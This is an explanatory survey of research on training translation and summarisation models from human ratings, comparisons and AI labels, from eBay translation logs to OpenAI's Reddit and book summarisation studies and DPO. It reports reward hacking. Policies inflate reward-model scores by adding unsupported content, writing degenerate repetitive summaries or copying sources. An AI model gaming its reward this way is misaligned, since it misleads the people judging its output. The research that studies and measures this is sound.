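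To check the ratings, three bilingual annotators scored 1,000 of the titles again. Their average scores did not correlate with the users' (−0.05), but they also hardly agreed with each other (kappa 0.12). Three other annotators looked at 2,000 of the users' ratings and endorsed only 42% of them, mostly the high ones. Users gave the translated title of a packet of bean seeds one star, while the annotators gave it an average of 4.66. The annotators may have been too generous, since the Spanish title left "Bean Bush" in English and moved "King" from one variety's name to another's. Product titles are strings of keywords, which makes them hard to score. The researchers also suspected that some users were rating the product, its picture or their purchase.

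They then trained a general English-to-Spanish system on the log in several ways.

| Training | BLEU on product titles |
|---|---|
| None | 28.38 |
| Users' ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| The same ratings, shuffled at random | 28.19 |
| Imitating only the translations with five stars | 34.35 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.16 |
| Imitating all the logged translations | 34.47 |

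Shuffled ratings worked just as well as the real ones, so the real ones contributed nothing. The general system improved a lot when it imitated five-star translations, but it improved about as much when it imitated a random selection. It had never seen product titles, and it improved because it was copying eBay's existing translation system, which had been exposed to them. Without the random selection for comparison, the researchers could easily have attributed the improvement to the users' ratings.

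They also trained a reward model on the ratings. It gave high scores to translations with serious faults, and training against it raised the predicted rating by 1.49 points but did not meaningfully change BLEU.

Search behaviour was more useful feedback. When a Spanish-speaking user typed a query, eBay translated it into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the user clicked on a title, eBay stored it with the query. One user searched for *candado bicicleta* (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title in which the system had translated "lock" as *cerradura*, a possible translation but not the word the user had typed.

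Kreutzer and colleagues used clicks only to select titles that had interested someone. They based the reward on the user's query, rewarding each word of a new translation that matched a word in the query. A system trained only on this reward would have learned just to repeat the query, so they also trained the system to imitate the 164,065 logged translations.

The share of query words that appeared in the translated titles was 46% for the general system, 63% after imitation alone and 68% with the search reward. BLEU was 34.52 with the search reward and 34.39 with imitation alone. Most of the improvement again came from imitation, but this time the feedback also helped. Queries show which words buyers use, and buyers have a good reason to choose them carefully, but queries give no information about the rest of the title. Nobody asked buyers whether the new titles were clearer.

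### Five-point ratings against pairwise choices

The star ratings may have failed because ratings are a poor form of feedback, or just because shoppers rate carelessly. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) recruited university students who knew German and English and showed them translations of TED talks beside the German. Sixteen students rated 800 translations from 1 to 5. Fourteen others saw the same translations in 400 pairs and chose the better one in each pair, or neither. A quarter of the items appeared twice, to test whether the students were consistent.

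The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

| | Between students | With themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Ratings adjusted for each student's strictness | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Adjusted ratings from the 8 most consistent students | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Pairwise choices | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Choices by the 5 most consistent students | 0.39 | 0.73 |

In 2020, Kreutzer and colleagues reviewed the study and concluded that translation comparisons are not easier to judge reliably than ratings. They relied on the figures of 0.51 and 0.39, which come from different students after different amounts of filtering. Before any filtering or adjustment, the two methods were equally reliable. Equal reliability still counts against the usual preference for comparisons, particularly because the researchers had chosen pairs that differed widely in quality according to an automatic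 metric. At WMT in 2007, ranking had produced better agreement than scoring, but the measure used there treated a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement, whereas alpha gives partial credit for near misses.

The students found comparisons slightly easier than ratings. When comparing, they had trouble choosing between two similar translations or two equally bad ones, and their choice didn't record whether both were good or both were terrible. When rating, they had trouble weighing one kind of error against another. A researcher can correct for a student who gives low ratings to everything, but can't make an equivalent correction for choices.

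The researchers then trained a reward model on the students' judgements. To stop it from memorising such a small set, they took about 80% of its training examples from 90,000 other translations scored with BLEU rather than by people.

The policy was a system trained on general texts, which scored 27.0 BLEU on TED talks. Training it with a reward model based on the students' ratings raised the score to 28.1, and a reward model based on their choices raised it to 27.8. Using the ratings directly, without a reward model, raised it to 27.5. The training was otherwise the same for both reward models, so the 0.3-point difference between them is evidence that the form of the feedback mattered.

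With a reward model based on BLEU scores for the same 800 translations, the system scored 28.2, hardly better than with the one based on the students' ratings. It reached 32.5 when the program could instead compare every new translation with its reference. So the small number of judged translations seems to have limited the system more than the students' inconsistency did. All these scores are automatic, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to judge the final translations.

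### Does the reward cause the improvement?

By then, several groups had reported that reinforcement learning improved translation. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) used it in a system with the best published results on one Chinese-to-English test. But the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) notes that Google's BLEU gains from reinforcement learning in 2016 did not show up when people judged the translations.

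Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, proposed that the improvements had little to do with the reward. If all rewards are positive, training raises the probability of every word the system draws, whether or not it is the right one. Over unlimited draws, equal rewards would cancel out, because a rare word gets a bigger boost when drawn. But training draws only a few words in each context, usually those that are already probable, and these become more probable still. The researchers call this the peakiness effect. Earlier work had found that sharpening a model's probabilities in this way can by itself improve automatic scores.

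Researchers tested how far a correct word could rise in the rankings of a simplified model with about 30,000 words. The correct word received 2 points, the ten words the model initially favoured received 1, and all others received none. Even after 100,000 updates, the correct word ranked first only if it had started second. In a real German-to-English system, the correct word started fourth or lower in about half the cases where the system's first choice was wrong.

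They then trained that system with rewards based on BLEU, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every output a reward of 1, which contains no information about quality, the score rose to 30.72. The judgements therefore seemed irrelevant for this system. If that were true in general, collecting ratings from users would be pointless.

*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) replied that such a test needs a system that can still improve. It compared two German-to-English systems on TED talks. One had already trained on the same talks, and the other only on general texts. The rewards were again BLEU scores.

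| Training | BLEU, system trained on the talks | BLEU, system trained on general texts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| BLEU reward, five translations per sentence | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on references | – | 29.38 |

No reward made much difference to the system already trained on the talks. The general system gained more than 4 points from an informative reward with a baseline, but nothing from a constant one. The constant reward also sharpened the general system's probabilities more than any informative reward did, so sharpening can't explain the gains. With a lower learning rate, the constant reward improved the general system by only 0.09 points.

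This is strong evidence that rewards can teach a system about an unfamiliar kind of text. It doesn't fully explain Choshen and colleagues' result, because their constant reward produced a gain of 0.41 points while Kiegeland and Kreutzer's produced almost none, even on familiar text. The two groups used different data and calculated the rewards differently, and neither study shows which difference was responsible. The best reinforcement learning result also required scores for five translations of each sentence, and a service that shows its users only one translation can't collect those. BLEU supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so the experiment can't show that people's ratings would have worked as well.

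### The same problems with large language models

Developers who train large language models with a reward model can now score several outputs for each sentence. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to translate subtitles for the Chinese video company Bilibili. The model produced a group of translations for each source text, and the training program subtracted the group's average reward from the reward for each translation. The group average is a new form of the baseline used in the earlier experiments. Li and colleagues didn't try a constant reward, so their work doesn't settle the dispute about sharpening.

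The reward model was trained on comparisons, despite the 2018 finding that ratings were easier to learn from. The better translation in each pair came from GPT-4o and the worse one from the small model being improved, with no person comparing them. Training on comparisons alone proved unstable, so the reward model was also trained to predict a numerical BLEU score. This fits the earlier finding that scores carry useful extra information, but it is not evidence about whether people give ratings or comparisons more reliably.

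Li and colleagues' clearest result concerns reward models that developers train once and then leave unchanged. The 2018 experiment with students had also used one, but the researchers deliberately kept the translation system from straying far from the kind of translations the reward model had been trained to score. Li and colleagues' first reward model identified the better of two translations 99.5% of the time. As the translation model continued training, the reward model's scores kept rising, but GPT-4o's assessments of the translations improved at first and then got worse. The translation model had started adding content that wasn't in the subtitles, and it ended up worse than a model trained only to imitate GPT-4o's translations of the same texts.

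The reward model was trained only on the original translation model's mistakes, so it couldn't detect the new ones. Li and colleagues therefore retrained it repeatedly on the translation model's latest outputs. They could do this easily because they automatically labelled those outputs as the worse translation in each pair. With human reviewers, every round of retraining would need a new set of judgements.

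## Reddit summaries trained on human comparisons: OpenAI's 2020 experiment

The translation researchers had either a few hundred careful judgements or many thousands of careless ones. In 2020 OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, paid for tens of thousands of careful judgements comparing summaries of Reddit posts, and used them to train a model to summarize. Developers later used much the same procedure to train conversational models.

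### Models that learned to copy

OpenAI's first attempt used less careful judgements than its 2020 experiment. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to summarise CNN/DailyMail news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit. The posts came from TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), a collection of posts whose writers had added short summaries. Workers hired through the labelling company Scale AI picked the best of four summaries at a time, making about 60,000 choices for each kind of text.

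Workers preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written references for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But the model was copying whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% of the time for news. Workers slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summaries.

The copying model's summaries were more accurate than those of a model trained only to imitate the references. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the copying model's were accurate for 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for the other model. The instructions told workers to penalise claims that weren't in the source, and didn't mention copying. But accuracy alone doesn't explain why workers rejected nearly all the human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some workers were checking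 only whether a summary was copied, which is much faster than checking whether it is good.

The workers' choices also differed from the researchers'. Two researchers picked the same Reddit summary out of four 61% of the time, while a researcher and a worker did so either 38% or 46% of the time (the paper gives both figures). Random picking would produce 25% agreement. The team kept retraining the reward model while the policy was learning, so they needed new choices quickly, which made quality control difficult. By the time they identified a careless worker, they had often already used that worker's choices. Ziegler and colleagues planned to collect judgements in large batches in future.

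### Closer supervision of the labellers

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues switched to batches and worked much more closely with the labellers. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements and wrote detailed instructions. They then hired labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and paid them by the hour so that nobody earned more by rushing.

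New labellers completed paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, the website immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Labellers could ask questions in a chat room, and some discussed their disagreements with the researchers on video calls. The researchers checked agreement throughout the project and dismissed the weakest labellers.

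The instructions defined a good summary as one that conveys the post faithfully to someone who reads only the summary. They listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Labellers made each comparison as follows:

1. They read both summaries without seeing the post, and wrote down what they understood each one to mean. This exposed ambiguities that they might have missed if they already knew the story.
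2. They read the post.
3. They used a nine-point scale to record which summary was better and how confident they were.

On a sample of these comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Guessing would produce 50% agreement. The labellers had therefore learned to apply the researchers' criteria about as well as the researchers did, but people using those criteria still often disagreed.

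One woman, for example, wrote that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother had left when she was 14, she was afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law, and she was having trouble organising her bridesmaids. One summary mentioned the bridesmaids but said that she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she hadn't said. Another said only that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which was accurate but left out most of the post. Four labellers chose the summary with better coverage, and three chose the accurate one.

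### From choices to a reward

The TL;DR collection has about 3 million posts. The team removed duplicates and unsuitable topics, and kept only posts whose own summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This left 123,169 posts, about two-thirds of them about relationships. The researchers fine-tuned models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to imitate the posters' summaries. The resulting supervised models were the starting point for three steps, which the team repeated as the project went on:

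1. Labellers compare pairs of summaries of the same post. The summaries come from the supervised models, the posters, the latest policy and best-of-*n* selection.
2. The researchers train a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. They train the policy to write summaries that the reward model scores highly.

By the end, the labellers had made 64,832 comparisons.

The reward model starts as a copy of the supervised model, with a new final layer that produces a single number instead of predicting the next token. Training adjusts it to reduce the average of this loss over all the comparisons:

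loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

Here *x* is the post, *y*₁ is the summary the labeller preferred, *y*₂ is the one the labeller rejected, *r* is the reward model's score, and the logarithm is natural. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that a labeller would prefer *y*₁.

Suppose a reward model gives 1.5 to an accurate summary of the Mill Street library story and 0.5 to the one that wrongly implies the library will reopen. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller would prefer the accurate summary. The table shows how the loss depends on the gap and the labeller's choice.

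| Gap between scores | Predicted chance that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring summary | Loss if the labeller does | Loss if the labeller doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

A mistake therefore adds much more to the loss when the model scores the rejected summary far above the preferred one than when the two scores are close. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The researchers shifted the scores so that the posters' own summaries averaged 0. The loss doesn't account for how confident the labeller was.

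This way of turning scores into probabilities is called the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each summary has a single level of quality, and that labellers disagree only because they judge it imperfectly. If half the labellers always favoured accuracy and the other half always favoured coverage, the reward model would give the two summaries in the wedding example about the same score, even though every labeller preferred one to the other.

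### Optimising with a penalty for drift

The policy also starts as a copy of the supervised model. For each summary it writes, it receives the reward model's score minus a penalty:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)]

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the policy gives summary *y* for post *x*, and π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the supervised model gives it. The constant β controls the size of the penalty, and the team set it to 0.05 for its main models. If the policy is 100 times as likely as the supervised model to write a summary, the penalty is 0.05 × log 100, or 0.23. The policy gains by writing that summary only if it scores at least 0.23 higher than what the policy would otherwise have written.

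The average of the logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted. The final 6.7-billion-parameter policy had a divergence of 14, so its average penalty was 0.7. In a 40-token summary, a divergence of 14 amounts to making each token about 1.4 times as probable as before.

The penalty encourages the policy to keep its summaries varied and similar to those that the reward model learned to judge. Ziegler and colleagues had trained a model without the penalty to continue stories cheerfully, using a program that detected positive reviews to set the reward. The model wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

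Stiennon and colleagues trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of the policy gradient that earlier researchers had used for translation. As in Nguyen and colleagues' translation experiments, the baseline is a prediction of the final reward by a second network, called the value function. The reward model scores only complete summaries, but changes in the value function's predictions from one token to the next help identify which tokens made a summary better or worse.

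Generating summaries is slow, so PPO reuses each batch for several updates (four in this experiment). After the first update, the summaries no longer come from the current policy, and further updates could change it too much. PPO therefore stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, commonly 20%, since the batch was generated. This limits the change from one batch, while the drift penalty limits the total change since the start of training. The larger policy generated about a million summaries during training, which took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 320 days.

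### Better than the posters' own summaries

Labellers then compared the models' summaries with the posters' own. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries 61% of the time, but those of a supervised model ten times as large only 43% of the time. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries about 70% of the time.

The trained policies also wrote longer summaries. To estimate the results at equal lengths, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted labellers' choices from which system had written each summary and how much the two summaries differed in length. With this adjustment, the larger policy's win rate fell by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. Length also explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size. The correction may remove some real improvement, because using the available space to cover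 more of the post is part of writing a good summary.

In another test, labellers scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The trained policies beat the supervised models on all four, with the widest margin on coverage. Coherence was high for every model. The larger policy got a perfect 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the posters' summaries and 20% for the supervised model.

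One poster had forgotten to tell her boss about her hours at a second job, so she had no shifts that week. The supervised model wrote that she had been scheduled for the wrong week. Labellers gave this summary 5 for accuracy and 3 overall. The larger policy's summary described the mistake correctly and got 7 for accuracy and 5 overall. The poster's own summary got 6 overall and, unlike the policy's, mentioned that she found her boss intimidating.

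The policy no longer relied on copying. About 46% of the two-word sequences in its summaries also appeared in the post in the same order, compared with 49% for the supervised model. More careful labelling may have helped, but the policy had also started from a supervised model. In the 2019 experiment, starting from a supervised model had by itself cut the copying of whole sentences from Reddit posts from 71% to 6%. But the researchers judged only 11 of 30 of the resulting summaries accurate, so this change had not been enough to produce good summaries.

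The labellers who judged the results had also provided the training data. Ziegler and colleagues had warned that a test like this shows only that a model has learned to satisfy its labellers, not that the labellers want the right things. In 2020, the researchers agreed with the labellers on 73% of the final comparisons, as often as the labellers agreed with one another. This rules out the kind of mismatch between researchers and labellers that had spoiled the earlier experiment. But the researchers had taught the labellers their own criteria, so their agreement doesn't show whether Reddit's readers would have made the same choices.

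The comparison with the supervised models was also uneven, as Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge. Labellers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, while the supervised models learned from the posters' own summaries. A fair test would have paid labellers to write good summaries for the same number of hours, but the team considered this too expensive. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons can improve a model beyond the quality of its existing examples, but not that comparing summaries is a better use of people's time than writing them.

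### From Reddit posts to news

The researchers then used the same policies, which had not been trained on news summaries, to summarise CNN/DailyMail articles. Labellers again scored overall quality from 1 to 7.

| Summaries by | Average score | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B supervised model, trained on Reddit | 4.41 | 127 |
| 6.7B policy, trained on Reddit comparisons | 5.25 | 175 |
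| 6.7B supervised model, trained on news | 5.40 | 300 |
| Human reference | 5.54 | 314 |
| T5, a larger model trained on news | 5.92 | 316 |
| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |

The policy trained on Reddit comparisons scored almost as well as the model trained on news, though its summaries were little more than half as long. Its scores rose by about 0.9 points for every extra 100 characters, so Stiennon and colleagues suggest that longer summaries would have scored higher. That is plausible but uncertain, because most of its summaries were within about 30 characters of their typical length, and few were long enough to test the prediction.

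Each article's first three sentences scored highest, so the researchers checked whether these labellers had also started to reward copying. They looked at 20 cases in which labellers had strongly preferred the article's opening to the reference. Thirteen of the references left out a key point, often because they were written for people who had already seen the headline, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the labellers' judgements were mostly reasonable. SummEval's experts had also rated the opening sentences above these references.

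### When more optimisation makes summaries worse

Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with different drift penalties, to find out how far they could safely optimize a policy for a reward model's score. Labellers compared the policies' summaries with the posters' own.

At first, the win rate rose as the policies drifted from the supervised model, which matched the reward model's predictions. With more drift, the predicted win rate kept rising but the actual one fell. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. The researchers call this overoptimisation, a form of reward hacking, which also occurs in translation.

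The final policies had KL divergences of 14 and 18, but the team also published summaries from a policy with a divergence of 250. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of other posts said in nearly the same words that someone was stubbornly postponing something, and many ended with a misspelt plea for help. They still conveyed the gist of the posts, but no labeller would have chosen them over an ordinary summary.

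Other tests showed which errors the final reward models could detect. When researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. It also gave higher scores to most summaries that labellers had slightly improved, but it was biased towards longer summaries. When an improvement made a summary longer, people preferred the new version 89% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher equally often. When an improvement made the summary shorter, people preferred the new version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63% or 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures).

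Training against such a reward model will exaggerate any preference for length that the labellers already have. The reward models also had faults that were easier to exploit. The researchers added "What should I do?" to reference summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the altered version higher than the original about two-thirds of the time, and the larger one did so about a quarter of the time.

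ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, was a worse target than a reward model. The researchers generated up to 2,048 summaries of each post with the smaller supervised model and used either ROUGE or a reward model to choose the best. As the number of candidates grew, the quality of the summaries chosen with ROUGE peaked earlier and at a much lower level than that of summaries chosen with the reward model. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between the supervised model's summaries. For summaries by the trained policy, its agreement was only about 50%, which is no better than guessing, while the larger reward model's was 62%.

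The experiment also showed that a policy's drift from the supervised model does not directly measure how much its summaries have worsened. When best-of-*n* selection and PPO reached the same average reward, labellers judged their summaries about equally good, although PPO had drifted further. A drift limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too strict or too loose for another.

### Training without a separate reward model

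Reinforcement learning with PPO requires several large models at once and careful tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the policy on comparisons directly. Their method, usually called DPO, starts from the same penalised reward. The policy that achieves the highest possible average has a known form:

π\*(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) *e*^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

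In other words, the best policy takes the starting model's probabilities and increases them for summaries with high rewards. *Z*(*x*) is the sum of the numerator over every possible summary of the post, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it, because there are far too many possible summaries. But the equation can also give the reward in terms of the policy:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [π\*(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

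The comparison loss uses only the gap between the rewards for two summaries of the same post. *Z*(*x*) is the same for both, so it cancels out. Replacing the rewards in that loss with these expressions gives a loss for the policy itself:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(*y*₁ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₁ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*₂ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₂ | *x*)])

A program can calculate every term from the two models' probabilities. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred summary and halved that of the rejected one. The logarithms of these ratios, 2 and 1/2, differ by log 4, or 1.39. Multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.69, and σ(0.69) is 0.67, so the policy implies a 67% chance that a labeller would prefer the preferred summary. Further training widens the gap, but by smaller steps as the implied chance approaches 100%.

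Rafailov and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on OpenAI's comparisons. They used GPT-4 to compare its summaries with the posters' own. DPO's summaries won 61% of the time and PPO's won 57%. On news articles, DPO's summaries won 36% of the time against the reference summaries and PPO's won 26%. When people compared the two methods' Reddit summaries, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time.

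When the researchers asked GPT-4 only which summary captured the important information better, it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. They therefore also asked it which summary was more concise, and this brought its choices closer to people's. With the added question, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% of the time in the comparison between DPO and PPO, and people agreed with each other 65% of the time.

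DPO is simpler, but it can't correct a bias in the comparisons. If labellers favour longer summaries, the policy learns that preference directly. DPO also trains on a fixed set of summaries, so nobody judges the new kinds of mistake the policy may start to make. Rafailov and colleagues left open how overoptimisation would affect DPO.

Later results on the same posts show how much comparisons between training methods depend on settings. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable token. Rafailov and colleagues found that PPO did best at 0 and that at high temperatures it could do as badly as the model without this training. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite, with PPO getting worse as the temperature fell, probably because its training used a temperature of 1. DPO improved as the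 temperature fell, and the paper's own method beat both at every temperature tested. In statistics, a doubly robust method still works if either of the two models it relies on is wrong. Because the results for PPO conflict, a method that beats PPO on this task may do so partly because of how the researchers set PPO up.

### Labels from a language model

DPO still needs people to make the comparisons. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested whether a language model could make them instead. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They used Google's PaLM 2 models, with the largest one labelling pairs of summaries from OpenAI's data:

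1. The model reads the instructions, the post and both summaries, and writes an explanation of which summary is better.
2. A program adds the explanation to the prompt and reads off the probabilities that the model gives to the answers "1" and "2".
3. The program repeats this with the summaries in the opposite order and averages the results, because models can favour whichever summary comes first or second.

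The result is a graded label, such as 60% for one summary and 40% for the other. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on the original human choices. They then used each reward model to train a small PaLM 2 model.

People preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to the supervised model's 71% of the time, and summaries from the policy trained on human labels 73% of the time, which is not a significant difference. When people compared the two policies directly, they preferred each half the time. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised model, but people still preferred them after the researchers adjusted for length. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining the two kinds of label worked no better than using human labels alone.

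The AI labels matched the human choices 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues compare this with the 73% to 77% agreement among people in OpenAI's study, but the comparison favours the model. They tested it only on pairs for which the labeller had chosen one of the two most confident points at either end of the nine-point scale, whereas the figures for people came from a sample that included difficult pairs.

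It's also unclear how much the accuracy of the labels matters. When the smallest PaLM 2 model did the labelling, its agreement with people fell to 63%, but the resulting policy still beat the supervised model 68% of the time, a drop from 71% that was not statistically significant. In a separate test of two policies, the one trained on more accurate labels was significantly better, but the researchers considered two policies too few to settle the question.

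The same small model was more useful when it scored summaries directly during training. It gave each new summary a probability for every score from 1 to 10, and the average score weighted by those probabilities was the reward, without a separate reward model. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those produced by training with a reward model built from the same small model's labels. One likely reason is that direct scoring doesn't rely on a reward model that becomes out of date as the policy changes, although a policy could still learn to exploit the scoring model's errors.

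*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes AI feedback as a way to supplement or replace human labels when those labels are scarce, expensive or inconsistent. But Lee and colleagues still had people judge the final summaries, and they recommend trained human experts for high-stakes fields such as medicine and law.

### Comparisons on which people disagree

OpenAI usually collected only one judgement for each comparison. Combining three would have raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the same budget would have covered fewer comparisons. The team also found that discarding labellers' low-confidence choices made the reward model less accurate.

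*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) investigated why uncertain comparisons might be useful. Some comparisons in OpenAI's data had judgements from many people. In one, all 22 labellers chose the same summary of a post about dating a married man. In another, 22 labellers split evenly between two summaries of a post about a road trip. A unanimous choice is reliable, but it may teach a reward model to recognise only obvious faults.

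They trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mixture of levels, and a random selection. The mixture produced the reward model that best predicted people's choices on new comparisons, and the low-agreement set produced by far the worst. They then compared the reward models' scores with the ratings that SummEval's experts had given to news summaries. The table shows the correlations as Kendall's tau and includes ROUGE-1, which counts single shared words, for comparison.

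| Scores from | Coherence | Consistency with the article | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-agreement set | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest-agreement set | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random selection | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The mixture was best for coherence and relevance but worse than ROUGE-1 for consistency with the article. Developers usually choose the reward model that best predicts people's choices on new comparisons. Here, that method would have selected a model much worse at recognising accurate news summaries than one trained only on the comparisons where people agreed most.

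## Book summaries: judging a text too long to check

A labeller can read a Reddit post in about a minute and then compare two summaries of it. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI's labellers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour to summarise it. A reviewer who hasn't read the book can tell whether a summary reads well, but not whether it is accurate or omits the main event.

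Researchers have tried dividing the book into pieces that people can check, giving reviewers a list of possible faults, and hiring people who had already read the book.

### Summaries of summaries

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to summarise short texts and applied it repeatedly:

1. A program cuts the book into short passages, at paragraph or chapter breaks where possible.
2. The model summarises each passage. It also sees its summaries of earlier passages, as many as will fit, so that it can follow the story.
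3. The program joins a group of these summaries, and the model summarises the result.
4. The program and the model repeat the third step until one summary remains.

An average book needs about 200 passage summaries and usually three rounds of merging.

| Stage | What the model summarises | Tasks per book | Maximum length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | About 600 tokens of the book | About 200 | 128 |
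| First merge | 10 to 13 passage summaries | About 20 | 192 |
| Second merge | Up to 8 merged summaries | A few | 384 |
| Final merge | The remaining summaries | 1 | 384 |

People can do or judge any of these tasks in minutes, because they read only what the model reads. Labellers wrote summaries, called demonstrations, for the model to imitate on some tasks. On other tasks they compared two of the model's summaries, judging how good each was for its length so that the model wouldn't learn to write longer ones. Wu and colleagues first trained the model on the demonstrations, then used the comparisons for RLHF, as in the Reddit experiment. The same model wrote the summaries at every stage. Each summary received its own reward, so a bad final summary did not lower the reward for the passage summaries it was based on.

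Practising the merging tasks is useful only if their inputs make sense, so the team began with the opening passages of each book, then added the first merge of those passages, and finally moved on to whole books.

The project also tested whether comparing summaries is a better use of people's time than writing them, which the Reddit experiment had left open. On the opening passages, a smaller model did clearly better when trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons than when trained on 20,000 demonstrations. With half as much data, the two methods did about equally well. Comparisons were also over three times as fast to collect, so they were a better use of people's time once the model could write a passable summary.

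### What readers of the whole books thought

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model had seen in training. Two labellers read each book and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed on the relative quality of the models' summaries nearly 80% of the time.

More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but most scored lower. Some human-written summaries also scored 5 or 6, but their average was well above the model's. All six non-fiction books were among the 11 whose machine summaries had the highest average ratings. The labellers complained most often that the model confused characters and attributed actions to the wrong ones. It also missed the main point of some books, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised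 Land* never mentioned his presidency.

### How errors spread upwards

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller who saw only that passage could easily have accepted the mistake.

The later stages would not correct this error, because labellers had instructions to judge each merged summary against the summaries it was made from, not the book. A merged summary that repeated the proposal would therefore count as accurate, and one that left it out might lose marks for omitting an important event.

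Small errors also accumulate across stages. If each stage garbled one claim in twenty, only 81% of the claims that survived all four stages would still be right. The whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single stage.

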